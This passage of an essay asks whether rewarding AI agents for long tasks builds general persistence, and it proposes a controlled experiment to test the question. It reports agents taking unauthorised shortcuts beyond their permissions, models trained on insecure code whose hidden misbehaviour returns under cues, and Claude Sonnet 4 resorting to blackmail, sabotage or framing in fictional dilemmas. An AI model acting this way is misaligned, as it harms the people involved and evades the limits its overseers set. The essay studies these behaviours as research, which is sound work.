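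An agent could also finish sooner by taking unauthorised shortcuts. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its permissions and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI had changed many parts of the training, from the text the model first learned from to the scoring of its attempts, so the result can't show how any one change affects persistence.

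### What the instructions say during training

Children who learned to say that effort helps in all their schoolwork later chose more hard work than children who learned to say it about a single task. Instructions during training can likewise change how widely a model applies what it learns.

A method called inoculation prompting makes use of this. Developers add an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait while the model learns from examples of it, then remove the instruction before people use the model. For example, training on insecure computer code can make a model misbehave in many other ways. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on such code with an instruction describing the assistant as malicious and evil. Once they removed the instruction, the models rarely misbehaved in those other ways.

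The models had still learned the behaviour. Telling them that they were evil brought it back, and instructing them to write insecure code, or even secure code, did so to some degree. The trait therefore depended on a cluster of related cues, including the topic of coding, and not only on the exact words used in training.

The same method might limit an agent's persistence to the tasks that need it. Developers could reward long attempts at coding while telling the agent that this particular job calls for trying everything, then leave that instruction out of other tasks. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), offers a simple model of how this could work, in which training mainly has to teach what the instruction does not already produce, and only some of that carries over to tasks without the instruction.

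Suppose an agent works past a sensible stopping point in 20% of ordinary runs and in 90% of runs when told to keep trying, and that training raises the rate to 100% in whichever condition is used. Training without the instruction raises the rate in ordinary runs by 80 points, to 100%. Training with the instruction adds only 10 points, and if half of that increase carries over to ordinary runs, the agent works too long in 25% of them.

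These figures are invented, and the inoculation experiments concerned traits such as giving harmful advice, not persistence. The method also depends on finding an instruction that brings out the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to do this, possibly because the untrained model refused to be harmful, and that the researchers had to choose the best of ten rewordings. Models seldom refuse to try hard, so persistence may be easier to bring out. But since cues brought back the insecure-code behaviour, an agent inoculated on coding might also return to excessive work whenever someone mentioned code.

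The wording of a request also affects models after training. *Motivation in Large Language Models*, which covers five models and more than 1,300 tasks, reports that discouraging language made models much less likely to choose a task and worsened their results. How hard a model works on one occasion may therefore depend on the wording of the request as well as on a lasting disposition.

### Teaching a principle or a behaviour

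Research on how models behave under moral pressure gives the best evidence that training can produce a broad disposition. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and the model misbehaved in 22% of cases.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI did the right thing, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also had the AI reason about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A set of conversations in which the AI advised users on their own ethical problems worked as well as a set of dilemmas 28 times its size. Training on these conversations also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment, although giving advice is quite different from acting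 alone with access to someone's email.

If persistence spreads in the same way, the reasons an agent is taught during training may matter as well as the length of its tasks. An agent rewarded for finishing coding jobs might learn a narrow habit. One that also learned why a person would want it to continue, and when that reason no longer applies, might make sensible decisions about a bakery's lost records too. But Kutasov and colleagues set out to teach principles, mostly by imitation, whereas the argument for general persistence concerns a side effect of rewarding long work. Their results show that a broad disposition is possible, but are weaker evidence on whether rewards alone would produce one.

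More varied training also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises, where the tools were of no use, the model improved faster on the dilemmas. However, in one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the story called the AI Claude than when it used another name, so its good behaviour depended partly on cues about which character it was playing.

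Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing how an AI should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models could learn different values from identical examples if the documents differed. Long tasks might therefore teach diligence to a model trained on documents about careful assistants who know when to ask for help, but stubbornness if the documents were about assistants who never give up.

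Developers can't rely on the effects of such training to spread. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that training meant to align a model with people's intentions "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If deliberate attempts to form a general character often fail, persistence learned as a by-product of long tasks may well be narrow too. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent has to keep going on every long task but faces a moral dilemma only occasionally. Training may therefore reinforce persistence far more often than honesty.

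### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with identical copies of one model, as Schulz did with the two-answer game. Using copies avoids a problem in animal experiments, where yoked partners are different individuals, which can bias the result however many pairs the experimenters test.

The training tasks should be tedious but easy, like copying nonsense words, so working for longer does not teach much skill. For example, an agent could open a folder, find the name of the next one, and continue until it reached a code word. It would have to open the folders one at a time, so it could not write a program to do the work. A long chain might have 80 folders and a short one 8. An agent with a 5% chance of stopping at each step would finish an 80-folder chain less than 2% of the time. The chains should therefore lengthen gradually, as the lever requirements did for rats.

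Six copies would separate the main explanations:

| Copy | Training |
|---|---|
| Long | Earns a reward for finishing long chains |
| Short | Earns the same number of rewards for short chains |
| Short with extra practice | Takes as many steps as the long copy, in short chains |
| Imitating | Learns to reproduce the long copy's successful runs, without rewards |
| Random | Learns from all the long copy's runs, with the same number of rewards placed at random |
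| Untrained | None |

The imitating copy matters because practice can produce much of the improvement that appears to come from reward. In Schulz's first experiment, compared with copies without any reward learning, copies that had controlled their rewards later gained 3.81 points more on a new task, and copies that had only learned to reproduce the same answers gained 3.35 points more. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) likewise reports that language models improved at mathematics and computer tasks while exploring without rewards.

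The random copy tests whether rewards have to follow finished work. Schulz's second experiment used a similar control, in which both copies learned from the same answers and received the same number of rewards. The copies whose rewards followed one particular answer still learned a new task faster, by 8.67 points.

Folders might also have some peculiarity, so a second set of copies could train on lists of logic puzzles like those in *Logic-RL* (2025), about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Each puzzle is generated from rules and has exactly one solution, which a program can check. The long version would list many easy puzzles, and the short version only a few.

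The transfer tasks should have little in common with either kind of training. An agent could trace a birth in parish registers, compare two contracts clause by clause, or revise a poem until it fitted a strict rhyme scheme. Each task would have a version the agent could complete and one it could not. Before the test, researchers would check that all the copies were equally good at single steps, such as reading one register entry. Otherwise a copy might continue longer only because it was better at the work.

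The most precise measure would be the probability that each copy stops when given the same half-finished record of someone else's work. Because every copy would continue from the same point, differences in earlier skill or luck could not affect how far the work had got. The measure should include every way of stopping, such as giving a final answer, reporting a problem or asking a person for help. Researchers would need access to the model's output probabilities, which open models provide.

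The copies should also be free to decide when to stop, because small differences in the chance of stopping at each step can add up over a run. If one copy has a 5% chance of stopping at each step and another has a 4% chance, their runs average 20 and 25 steps. Run lengths vary a great deal, however, so researchers would need about 300 runs from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

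Tool calls would be a better measure of work than tokens. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a short answer may involve a lot of computation, whereas a model cannot open a parish register without a tool call. Researchers should also count the tokens in each step separately, because a copy of the model that has only become wordier is not more persistent.

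Two methods from animal research could test how much work a copy will do for a larger reward. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) describes a procedure in which the number of responses required for each reward doubles, from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32, until the animal gives up. A copy could similarly earn a point for each batch of records it checks, with every batch twice as large as the last. In the second method, the copy would choose between a long job for more points and a short job for fewer. If the long copy chose the long job even when both earned the same, it would have learned to prefer long work, not just to accept it for more points. But points mentioned in an instruction may not matter to a model as food matters to a rat, so researchers would first need to check that all the copies choose more points over fewer when the work is equal.

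Each transfer task would have two versions, one with the tools and wording used in training and one with unfamiliar tools and several neutral phrasings. The table gives each view's prediction for tasks that cannot be completed.

| View | Long copy compared with short copies, unfamiliar cues | Long copy compared with short copies, training cues | Imitating copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward builds general persistence | Less likely to stop | Less likely to stop | More likely to stop than the long copy |
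| Reward builds persistence tied to cues | No difference | Less likely to stop | More likely to stop than the long copy, with training cues only |
| Practice at long work is enough | Less likely to stop | Less likely to stop | Same as the long copy |
| Only skill carries over | No difference | No difference | No difference |

If only skill carries over, the long copy might finish more of the solvable tasks, but it would be no more likely to keep working on the impossible ones. Another possibility is that the long copy has learned to expect a solution, which could be tested by telling every copy that some tasks are impossible. If the long copy then stopped as early as the short copies, it had probably learned that expectation and had not become more willing to work in general.

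One set of six copies would not be enough, however many runs each made, because a single training run can give an unusual result. The researchers would need to repeat the training from several starting points and in at least two model families, counting each set of copies as one observation. They should then give all the copies the same further training on ordinary short tasks and test them again. If the difference disappeared after a few hundred short tasks, it would matter little to developers, who keep training their models. A lasting difference would be much closer to what Eisenberger meant by industriousness.
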